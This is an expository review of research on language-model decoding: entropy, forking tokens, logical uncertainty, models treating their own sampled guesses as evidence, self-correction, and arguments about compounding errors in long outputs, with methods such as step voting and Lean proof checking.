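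Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and tuned models, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9 throughout and computed entropy over the remaining tokens, so the rare tokens that might derail a text were excluded. The tasks also differed. They also didn't compare the entropy with log loss on human text, so the decline may partly be the normal effect of a longer context, which makes any text easier to predict.

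They also replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens. Entropy jumped, consistent with the rare-token model's assumption that unfamiliar text raises it, but came back down as the language model kept writing. So a derailment need not be permanent, at least under truncation. But low entropy afterwards doesn't show whether the text made sense again or became repetitive.

### Whether the trade is necessary

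In principle a model can have calibrated entropy without losing diversity. Braverman and colleagues proved this with a temperature that applies to whole texts. They raise each text's probability to the power 1 + α, then divide by the total over all texts so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the right α, entropy equals log loss, which is no higher than before. But the total runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it.

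Cao and colleagues found an approximation that works token by token. It uses the future entropy of a token, which is the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model picks that token:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α) × e^(−α × future entropy)

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 1%. The rest of the text has an entropy of 200 nats after the first token and 250 nats after the second, which is the sort of token that derails a text. An ordinary temperature keeps their probabilities equal, but the new rule, with α = 0.05, makes the second token about 12 times less likely than the first. The method preserves diversity by keeping harmless rare words like the first.

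The proof assumes that some procedure can learn to predict future entropy with a small average error δ on new text, which seems reasonable. Under this assumption, the adjusted model's total entropy over T tokens is within about 2Tδ of its log loss, and the log loss doesn't rise. The algorithm is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and vocabulary token, or 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens. But the result shows that the trade-off between stability and diversity comes from the known methods and isn't inevitable.

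*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces EPIC, a practical method related to this idea. EPIC looks only four tokens ahead and estimates the entropy for just the few candidates that could still be chosen. Its entropy stayed close to the target, while that of top-k, top-p and min-p did not, even after tuning. An AI judge preferred its stories to those from min-p sampling 58% of the time, against 54% for top-k.

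On school mathematics problems, EPIC scored 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for always taking the most likely token. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of 1/82, so the test may have had only 82 questions and the lead may be five answers. Looking four tokens ahead can catch an immediate jump into gibberish, but not a choice whose consequences appear a page later.

### A few tokens carry most of the entropy

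Entropy is spread unevenly over a generated text, which an average does not show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. About half of the positions had entropy below 0.01 nats, so the next token was nearly certain. Only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total.

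Some of these uncertain tokens determine how the text ends. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls them forking tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for them in answers from GPT-3.5, now an old model. They generated one answer to each question and listed the alternatives at each token that had a probability of at least 5%. They then sampled 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they tested only about 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

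One question asked for the name of an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the answer, the continuations most often ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney. The next token was "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from there nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name. If the model had sampled "Robin" instead, most would have ended with the right one. Other forks were less obvious. In an arithmetic problem about electricity costs, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

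Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes of this kind, and found at least one in 63% of the answers on a letter puzzle, 43% on a general knowledge test and none on a simple coin-flip task. They also estimated the chance of generating a whole answer without sampling a token that would greatly shift the final result, which averaged between 13% and 33% depending on the task. So one acceptable answer is little evidence of what the same model would write on the next run.

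However, high entropy is a poor guide to where the forks are. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's", which makes no difference to the answer, and resamples continuations to find the choices that change it. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens that set the plan for a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens set a plan. The rest varied the wording or belonged to routine calculation. Some of the entropy in calculations reflects a result the model has not computed. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' physics questions, the formula GPT-3.5 wrote came to 8.9, but the model gave 9 a probability of 54% as the first digit and 8 a probability of 29%, and it answered 9.8.

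Newer models also seem to have forks, though researchers disagree about which tokens they are. In Qwen3-8B, the tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which connect one step of an argument to the next. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selected forks by the model's confidence and found mostly variables, digits and operators. On one year's AIME problems, 83% of these forks came during a key step or right after it.

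Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for positions with more than 0.672 nats of entropy and for the rest. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions did far less damage than raising it at the low-entropy ones, where extra randomness could turn the output into nonsense. Low-entropy positions often have only one sensible next token, so almost any other draw is a mistake.

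## What goes wrong when a model guesses an answer it has not worked out?

Entropy doesn't show why a model is uncertain. When GPT-3.5 split its probability between two digits on a physics question from Bigelow and colleagues, at most one of them could be right, whereas the same split between two adjectives in a story would have been harmless.

### Three reasons for an uncertain next token

The table shows three prefixes after which a made-up model gives one token 70% and another 30%. The entropy is 0.61 nats each time.

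| Text so far | 70% | 30% | Source of the uncertainty | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By six it was already | dark | raining | The writer has a free choice | Both |
| The current year is | 2024 | 2021 | The model lacks a fact | At most one |
| 6,847 × 3,592 = 24,5 | 9 | 8 | The model has not done the multiplication | 9 |

In all three rows, sampling draws the less likely token three times in ten. This adds variety to the story, but in the other two rows it can produce a false statement that later text may depend on. Bigelow and colleagues use the current year as an example because a model that writes 2021 will name a different British head of state from one that writes 2024.

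*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that entropy doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it can't distinguish desirable variety from missing knowledge. Machine learning researchers usually call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The multiplication would count as epistemic, but unlike with the unknown year, the model needs no more information to work out the answer.

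This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that is already fixed by what one knows but that one hasn't yet computed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain it in *Logical Induction* with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, and we can resolve that only by looking at the coin. We might instead be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done that calculation, in which case we can resolve our uncertainty by thinking for longer.

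Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation that has not been done. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A probability of 10% would break the rules, although a sensible person would give that answer before calculating.

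Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no efficient way to predict such digits. It treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits. The algorithm is too inefficient to use, but it illustrates a reasonable policy, which is to base the probability of a claim one can't yet check on how often similar claims are true.

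If a language model can't finish a multiplication in the computation available for one token, next-token training pushes it to give each digit a probability that matches how often that digit is right in such cases, because this minimises log loss. A 70% probability for a digit can therefore be a very good forecast. Sampling then picks one digit and writes it as a statement, and the text doesn't record that it was a guess.

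### One wrong digit

The full product in the table is 24,594,424. Under teacher forcing, a 70% probability on the 9 adds only 0.36 nats to the loss. In free-running generation, the model has a 30% chance of drawing the 8, which makes the prefix "6,847 × 3,592 = 24,58".

No correct text contains that prefix, so no further digits can make the product right. Even if the model gets all the remaining digits right, it writes 24,584,424, which is 10,000 too low. People do publish arithmetic mistakes, so real text may contain similar prefixes. But the writer usually continues as if the answer were right, because a writer who noticed the mistake would have corrected it before publishing.

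Suppose an answer needs ten such steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Ten free choices with the same probabilities have the same total entropy, 6.1 nats, but every combination is acceptable.

Always taking the most likely digit would give the right answer here, because the 9 has the higher probability, but it could still often be wrong on other products. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate over many products, so that the most likely digit is right 70% of the time and the second most likely 30%. Sampling then gives the right digit 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and always taking the most likely digit raises this only to 70%. Ten such steps in a row would all be right 0.4% of the time with sampling and 2.8% of the time without it.

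### Treating a guess as evidence

If a competent author had written the 8, it would be good evidence about the product. A model that continues from its own 8 as if such an author had written it is treating its own sampled output as evidence about the world. This mistake is called an auto-suggestive delusion. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game called prize-or-frog.

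One of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which list the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a 50% probability and samples one, say box 1.

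If the model now conditions on its own action as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the chance that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain of box 2 if it had sampled that instead.

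The calculation is right for someone watching the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice did not. Causal inference treats such a choice as an intervention, written do(opened 1), and removes the factor for how likely the expert was to make it:

P(prize in 1 | do(opened 1)) = ½

The model should expect a prize half the time, as it did before choosing.

In this example the model has learned the records perfectly. If it writes both the choice and the contents of the box, its text will match the records, because it will always write that the chosen box held the prize. The delusion matters when the contents come from a real box, because half the time the box holds a frog and the model has to continue from a prefix that never appears in the records. In ordinary text, a reader checking a date or a product is like someone opening the box.

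Auto-suggestive delusion differs from the mismatch that the DAgger algorithm was designed to correct. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But if the expert acted on information missing from the records, the delusion remains however large the model and its dataset are.

Another test used a longer game with five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table, calculated from these settings, shows the probability that arm 3 is the best as a model that doesn't know the best arm makes its first pull.

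| Stage | Treating the pull as evidence | Treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing arm 3 | 60% | 20% |
| If arm 3 pays out | 82% | 43% |
| If arm 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

If a model treats its own choice of an arm as evidence that the arm is good, a losing pull makes it more confident in that arm. The choice multiplies the odds by 6 and the loss divides them by only 3, so each losing pull doubles the odds that the arm is better than any given alternative.

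Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. When pulls were treated as evidence, one run settled on the best arm, another pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 even though it gave a reward only five times, and the third mostly pulled a different wrong arm. When pulls were treated as interventions, all three runs explored more and were mainly pulling the best arm by the end. These results fit the table, though three runs are only an illustration.

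In language, the hidden information is whatever the writer knew or intended but left out of the text. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to have little effect when the prompt and other outside text already reveal most of this information, and a large effect when they reveal little. Logical uncertainty is an unusual case, since the factors 6,847 and 3,592 fully determine their product. But a model that has not done the multiplication is in much the same position as a player facing a closed box.

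This is hard to fix because text does not come divided into evidence and interventions. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model sample its own action during training and then having an expert show what they would have done, but this requires an available expert. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) instead retrains a model on its own output, which reduced the delusion in a padlock game.

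### Why training may encourage the mistake

Pretraining rewards a language model for using every new statement it reads, because doing so lowers its log loss on nearly everything it reads. Suppose a training text begins "The mill at Aldmere burned down in 1874", and the model has no other information about Aldmere. Treating the fire as a fact helps the model predict the rest of the text, which may mention a rebuilding in 1876 or the ruined owner. Almost any sentence could contain something new, since the author had information from outside the model.

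When a model samples "1874" from its own range of guesses, the year gives it no new evidence about the correct date. If the model then treats the year like any other statement, it will base the rest of the history on it.

Tuning a model to give expert answers could strengthen this tendency. Developers reward good answers, so the tuned model writes as a well-informed author would. When such an author gives a date, it is probably right, and the author is unlikely to withdraw it two lines later. The more reliable the author a model imitates, the more its later text will rely on its own guesses. Training the model to admit ignorance is harder than training it to be right, because whoever rewards "I don't know" has to know what the model knows as well as the correct answers.

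This argument is plausible, but some of the same behaviour has a simpler explanation. Polished writing contains few retractions, so a model that imitates it will rarely retract anything, whether or not it treats its guesses as evidence. A model's own text can also be informative, for instance when it records the result of a calculation.

An experiment at Google DeepMind helps to separate these effects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it change its answer, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some trials they added advice, supposedly from another model.

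Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information, yet raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

Gemma didn't simply repeat whatever answer it saw. When Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and swapped in a wrong first answer, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. Its bias towards the visible answer also disappeared when they attributed that answer to another language model of similar size. If Gemma treated every statement as outside information, the other model's answer should have influenced it too, so the habit from pretraining is not enough to explain the result. The argument about expert tuning fits better, since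 the expert is supposed to be speaking in a chat model's own turn. Kumaran and colleagues themselves suggest a tendency towards self-consistency.

Models can tell their own text apart from other text to some degree. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters had much lower entropy after its own text than after text by other models. The base model showed almost no difference. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers inserted a word into the replies of Anthropic's Claude models, the models usually described it as an accident. They did so less often if the researchers had also added the word's internal representation to the model's processing of the earlier text. But a model that recognises its own text does not necessarily discount it, and Gemma gave more weight to an answer it took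 to be its own.

### Snowballing answers in 2023

The best-known early experiments used questions that a model had little chance of answering in one step. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

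GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%, so they usually answered before doing any written work. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve large enough prime or route problems in the step that produces a single token. GPT-4 averaged 16.6% accuracy and ChatGPT 39.87%.

The models gave false explanations for their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues put each false claim to the same model in a new session, GPT-4 identified 87.03% of its own as wrong and ChatGPT 67.37%. They called such claims snowballed hallucinations, because an earlier wrong answer had led the model to make a claim it could otherwise identify as false.

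Logical uncertainty may explain why the first answer was so often wrong. Only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "No" is a reasonable guess if the model hasn't tested the number. But every number in the test was prime. The natural continuation after "No" is a factorisation, and a prime can't be factored into smaller numbers.

The low accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how the models would have done on a balanced set. Because the claim in every recognition question was false, a general lean towards "No" would also have raised the recognition rates. Even so, the models contradicted themselves on simple facts, which a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain.

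Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Asking the models to think step by step helped much more, reducing errors to zero on the questions about senators, at most 10% on those about primes and at most 30% on those about flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. A false step in the reasoning could lead the model to make further false claims, just as a false "No" had.

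Newer models still do some of this. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that one unsupported claim made the next 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely in Qwen3 models, with larger increases in larger models. In the same experiments, entropy jumped when a model made the first unsupported claim in an answer, then halved within a single token. The gap between the model's predictions and those of a larger Qwen3 model took three to five tokens to halve.

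A detector that flags high entropy would therefore flag the model's guess but not its elaboration on the guess. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, had a similar weakness. In a run of unsupported claims, its scores were about 30% lower on the later claims than on the first.

### Working first and taking answers back

Much of this argument assumes that a model commits to an answer before working it out and then sticks to it. Reasoning models often do neither. Before giving its final answer, such a model could write

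6,847 × 3,600 = 24,649,200
6,847 × 8 = 54,776
24,649,200 − 54,776 = 24,594,424

Each line of working is easier than the original multiplication, so the model is less uncertain about each digit it writes. Unlike a guess, the working also records computation that the model can use when it writes later tokens.

A model that checks its steps can recover from some of its mistakes. Suppose it gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, notices 90% of its wrong results, never rejects a right one, and retries a step whenever it notices a mistake. Each step then ends correctly with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. All ten steps succeed about 66% of the time, compared with 2.8% without checking.

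How often models correct their own errors depends a great deal on their training. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the supplied answer was 3. An ordinary chat model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own answer.

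Tsui's measure of the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot for errors in a model's own text averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the non-reasoning models' blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B had the knowledge to correct errors in its own turn but rarely used it unprompted. With reasoning switched off, it reached the right answer after such an error 12% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly above its 84% with reasoning on.

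Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in examples used for tuning. The median was zero per example in most datasets for ordinary chat models, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning text. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. This supports the simpler explanation that models seldom retract statements because their tuning data contain few retractions.

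The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected when the same mistakes came from the user. They may have been unable to recognise the rest, or may have missed them for some other reason.

A model with a small blind spot can still recover poorly from errors. On one of Tsui's mathematics sets, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters was right 48.9% of the time after an error in its own turn and 49.1% after the same error from the user. Its blind spot was almost zero, but about half its answers were wrong.

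In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of open models and compared their performance with and without them. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some passages addressed an unrelated question, and others contained a wrong solution to the right question. When asked, the larger models recognised nearly all the unrelated passages as unhelpful. Yet accuracy fell sharply when these same passages appeared in the models' own reasoning, and in the worst case the models lost 92% of their original accuracy.

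Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short unrelated passage. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its work but only checked steps within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to no more than about half its normal level. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because a model would rarely start solving an unrelated problem by itself. The models are also from early 2025.

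Latent-reasoning models do part of their work in internal states instead of tokens, so they can drop a wrong guess before it enters the text and needs retracting. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the leading answer to multiple-choice questions through those states and found that it reversed in 32% of cases. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others, and 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. The rejected answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question.

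More thinking helps most when the uncertainty is logical, meaning that the model could work out the answer from information it already has. A model can work out a product from its factors, but if it never learned someone's date of birth, further reasoning may only replace one guess with another. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested models trained on a mixture of direct reasoning and reasoning that doubles back. Doubling back improved their results on arithmetic with altered rules but worsened them on factual questions. By default, the models doubled back too little on the arithmetic and too much on the factual questions.

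## Must a long enough output go wrong?

The best-known argument against long outputs from language models multiplies together each step's chance of being right, as in the ten-step example, but with a much smaller error rate and many more steps.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has made the argument in several talks. A slide by LeCun (2024) states that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning models that generate each token from the ones before it. It defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Suppose that this probability is the same at every token, that it doesn't depend on earlier tokens, and that a text which leaves the set never gets back in. Then

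P(a text of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is 0.7%, and at 10,000 it is 0.005%.

Better training can lower e, but if e is above zero, the result still approaches zero as the text grows. LeCun concludes that nobody can make such models factual or non-toxic, and that "They are not controllable". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land, he noted in his slides that the argument assumes independence, and called the problem unfixable without a major redesign.

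The algebra is correct, so any objection must be to the premises. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: errors are independent, their rate is constant, and the model can't recover from them.

### Independent errors at a constant rate

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption makes a large difference to the result. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token text has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, 37% of texts have no errors. At the same error rate, none are error-free if every text contains exactly one wrong token, but 99.9% are if one text in a thousand is wrong at every token and the rest have no errors.

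Errors are likely to cluster somewhat, because some prompts are harder than others. If e is 0.0001 on half of all prompts and 0.0019 on the other half, the average is still 0.001, but 53% of 1,000-token texts are correct, compared with 37% if e were 0.001 on every prompt. At 5,000 tokens, the figures are 30% and 0.7%.

LeCun's conclusion can survive without independence, however. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general formula for errors that are final:

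P(no failure in n steps) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

Here λₜ is the chance of failing at step t among runs that haven't failed yet. The formula is exact however the steps depend on each other. In the example with two kinds of prompt, λ falls from 0.001 towards 0.0001, because easy prompts make up a growing share of the runs that haven't failed.

The product goes to zero only if the λs add up to infinity. If λ starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 0.1% with each token, they add up to 1, and a text of any length has at least about a 37% chance of being correct. There is no general reason to expect λ to fall this steadily. A longer context makes human text easier to predict, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy per step got worse as its tasks went on.

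Uneven error rates within a text help much less. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tokens are certain to be right and the other 200 each have a 0.5% chance of error. The text is correct with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, the same as if every token had a 0.1% chance of error. So even if a few forking tokens carry most of the uncertainty, longer texts will still tend to go wrong more often unless they have fewer such tokens per page.

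### Improbable text and wrong text

A related argument does not use e. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a summary of LeCun's case by a commenter called Razied. In the discussion that followed, one side argued that long sampled texts become extremely improbable under the distribution of real text.

With P and Q as before, let h(P) and h(Q) be their entropies per token and d the KL divergence from Q to P per token. Under P, a typical real text of n tokens has a probability of about e^(−n·h(P)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A typical sampled text has a probability of about e^(−n·(h(Q) + d)). The ratio of the second to the first is

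e^(−nτ), where τ = h(Q) + d − h(P)

If τ is even slightly above zero, sampled texts become exponentially less probable than real ones as length increases. On this view, the model must be working far outside its training data and can write well only if it generalises unusually far.

The reply was that the exponential comes mostly from multiplying n factors. Two good novelists with slightly different habits would also write books that are extremely improbable under each other's distributions. A model only has to continue sensibly from wherever it is, which doesn't require reproducing the exact distribution of human text.

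Reversing the earlier coin example supports the reply. If the real coin lands heads 52.2% of the time and the model writes records of a fair one, τ is about 0.0019 nats. After 10,000 tosses, a typical record from the model is about 260 million times less probable under P than a typical real one, though again no individual toss is wrong. The most probable record is 10,000 heads in a row, which the coin would essentially never produce. Probability under P is therefore a poor measure of quality, whether it is high or low. τ can also be negative, contrary to the first side's claim, as it is for a model that writes only heads.

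The model may still not have learned to continue correctly after its own mistakes, which was part of the original worry. The web is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to write correctly after one. It contains far fewer chess commentaries in which the writer reports the capture of a queen that is still on the board and then corrects the mistake. A model's grammar might therefore stay correct at any length while its account of the game becomes incoherent.

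### How long a task can be

Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's assumptions to make a more optimistic point. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, the number of steps it completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

The table gives approximate values.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
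| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete ten times as long, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Each halving of the error rate, from 99% accuracy to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, doubles the feasible length. Scores on short tests would therefore flatten while that length kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues connect this with measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months.

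The right-hand column is more relevant to limits on behaviour. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but it can take only about 10 steps if that chance has to be 99%. If the steps are tokens and the developer wants at most one breach in 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the error rate per step, e, can be no higher than about one in ten million.

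That is a demanding target, but (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't make it impossible. LeCun's conclusion that the models are uncontrollable relies on n growing indefinitely, whereas real answers end. The formula does imply that a fixed limit per answer won't prevent every breach, since a million such answers would contain about a hundred breaches.

### Taking errors back

The assumption that models can't recover from errors is false for many tasks, since they can correct their working before they answer. The chance of a right answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer, whereas (1 − e)ⁿ can never rise with n. One could keep the formula by counting only the errors that the model never repairs, but then e would depend on everything the model writes afterwards, and nobody could work it out from the probabilities at one token.

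Other errors are permanent. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can't take back a payment it has sent. A chatbot that has given a user weapons instructions can't withdraw them by apologising. So the premise that errors can't be undone fits violations of a model's limits better than it fits wrong answers, at least when the output reaches the user before anything checks it.

Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a model with three states, called clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q = 0.03. A contaminated run fails for good with probability b = 0.05, returns to clean with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. The average number of steps before failure follows from two equations, one for each starting state:

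T(clean) = 1/q + T(contaminated)

T(contaminated) = (1 + r × T(clean)) / (r + b)

Solving them gives T(clean) = (q + r + b) / (qb). The table, calculated from these settings, shows how much depends on r.

| Recovery rate r | Average steps to failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Not failed after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 0.25 | 220 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 77% | 7% |
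| 0.95 (the maximum) | 687 | 87% | 23% |

Without recovery, a run takes 33 steps on average to become contaminated and 20 more to fail. With r = 0.5, clean runs become contaminated just as often, but ten out of eleven times they recover instead of failing.

Recovery only slows the decay here, because every contamination carries some risk of permanent failure. If b is zero, the chance that the run is clean instead settles at r / (q + r), which is 94% for r = 0.5. Miranda proposes testing whether a two-state model of this kind fits real success rates better than (1 − e)ⁿ, but reports no data. The answer will probably differ between tasks, because it depends on how many of their errors are permanent.

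The three-state parameters are illustrative. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude as the annotator, and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate a recovery rate, but it suggests that another reader could have caught many of the errors.

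### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to catch errors in solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to GPT-4.1-mini for every vote on a move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The model therefore never works from a long record of its own output. The system samples answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

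1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, taking a single answer per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can in principle handle much longer tasks.

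MAKER solved the puzzle without an error when the winning answer to each step had to lead by three votes. This is strong evidence that a long task can succeed despite a small error rate per step. But the errors had to be close to independent across samples. In two test runs on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, though one move in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

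Voting makes errors more likely when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 0.4 chance of being right and there is only one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13 pieces a side, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of those moves. Voting on each move never solved it, although the same method had completed a task of a million steps. The hardest step can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

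Their own method solved it 76% of the time. When simple votes disagree, the model writes out eight moves, so that a bad move can lead to a visible contradiction while the model can still revise it. The method then combines votes from sequences that start at the current position and at the previous one. Giving each call only the current position protects the model from its earlier errors, but also removes the later moves that might expose a new one. The difficult moves varied between models, so combining several models might help too.

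### Proofs that a computer checks

An external checker can filter out errors even when the right answer isn't the most common one. If a model gets a step right only 10% of the time but a program reliably rejects wrong attempts, the model needs ten attempts on average and no error gets through. Miranda gives the example of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language.

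In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders.

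If each token had carried an independent chance of ruining the whole project, that chance would have had to be below one in nine billion for the project to have even odds of success. The agents were almost certainly less accurate than that. The project could survive their mistakes because Lean rejected faulty proofs and a failed attempt at one theorem left the others intact.

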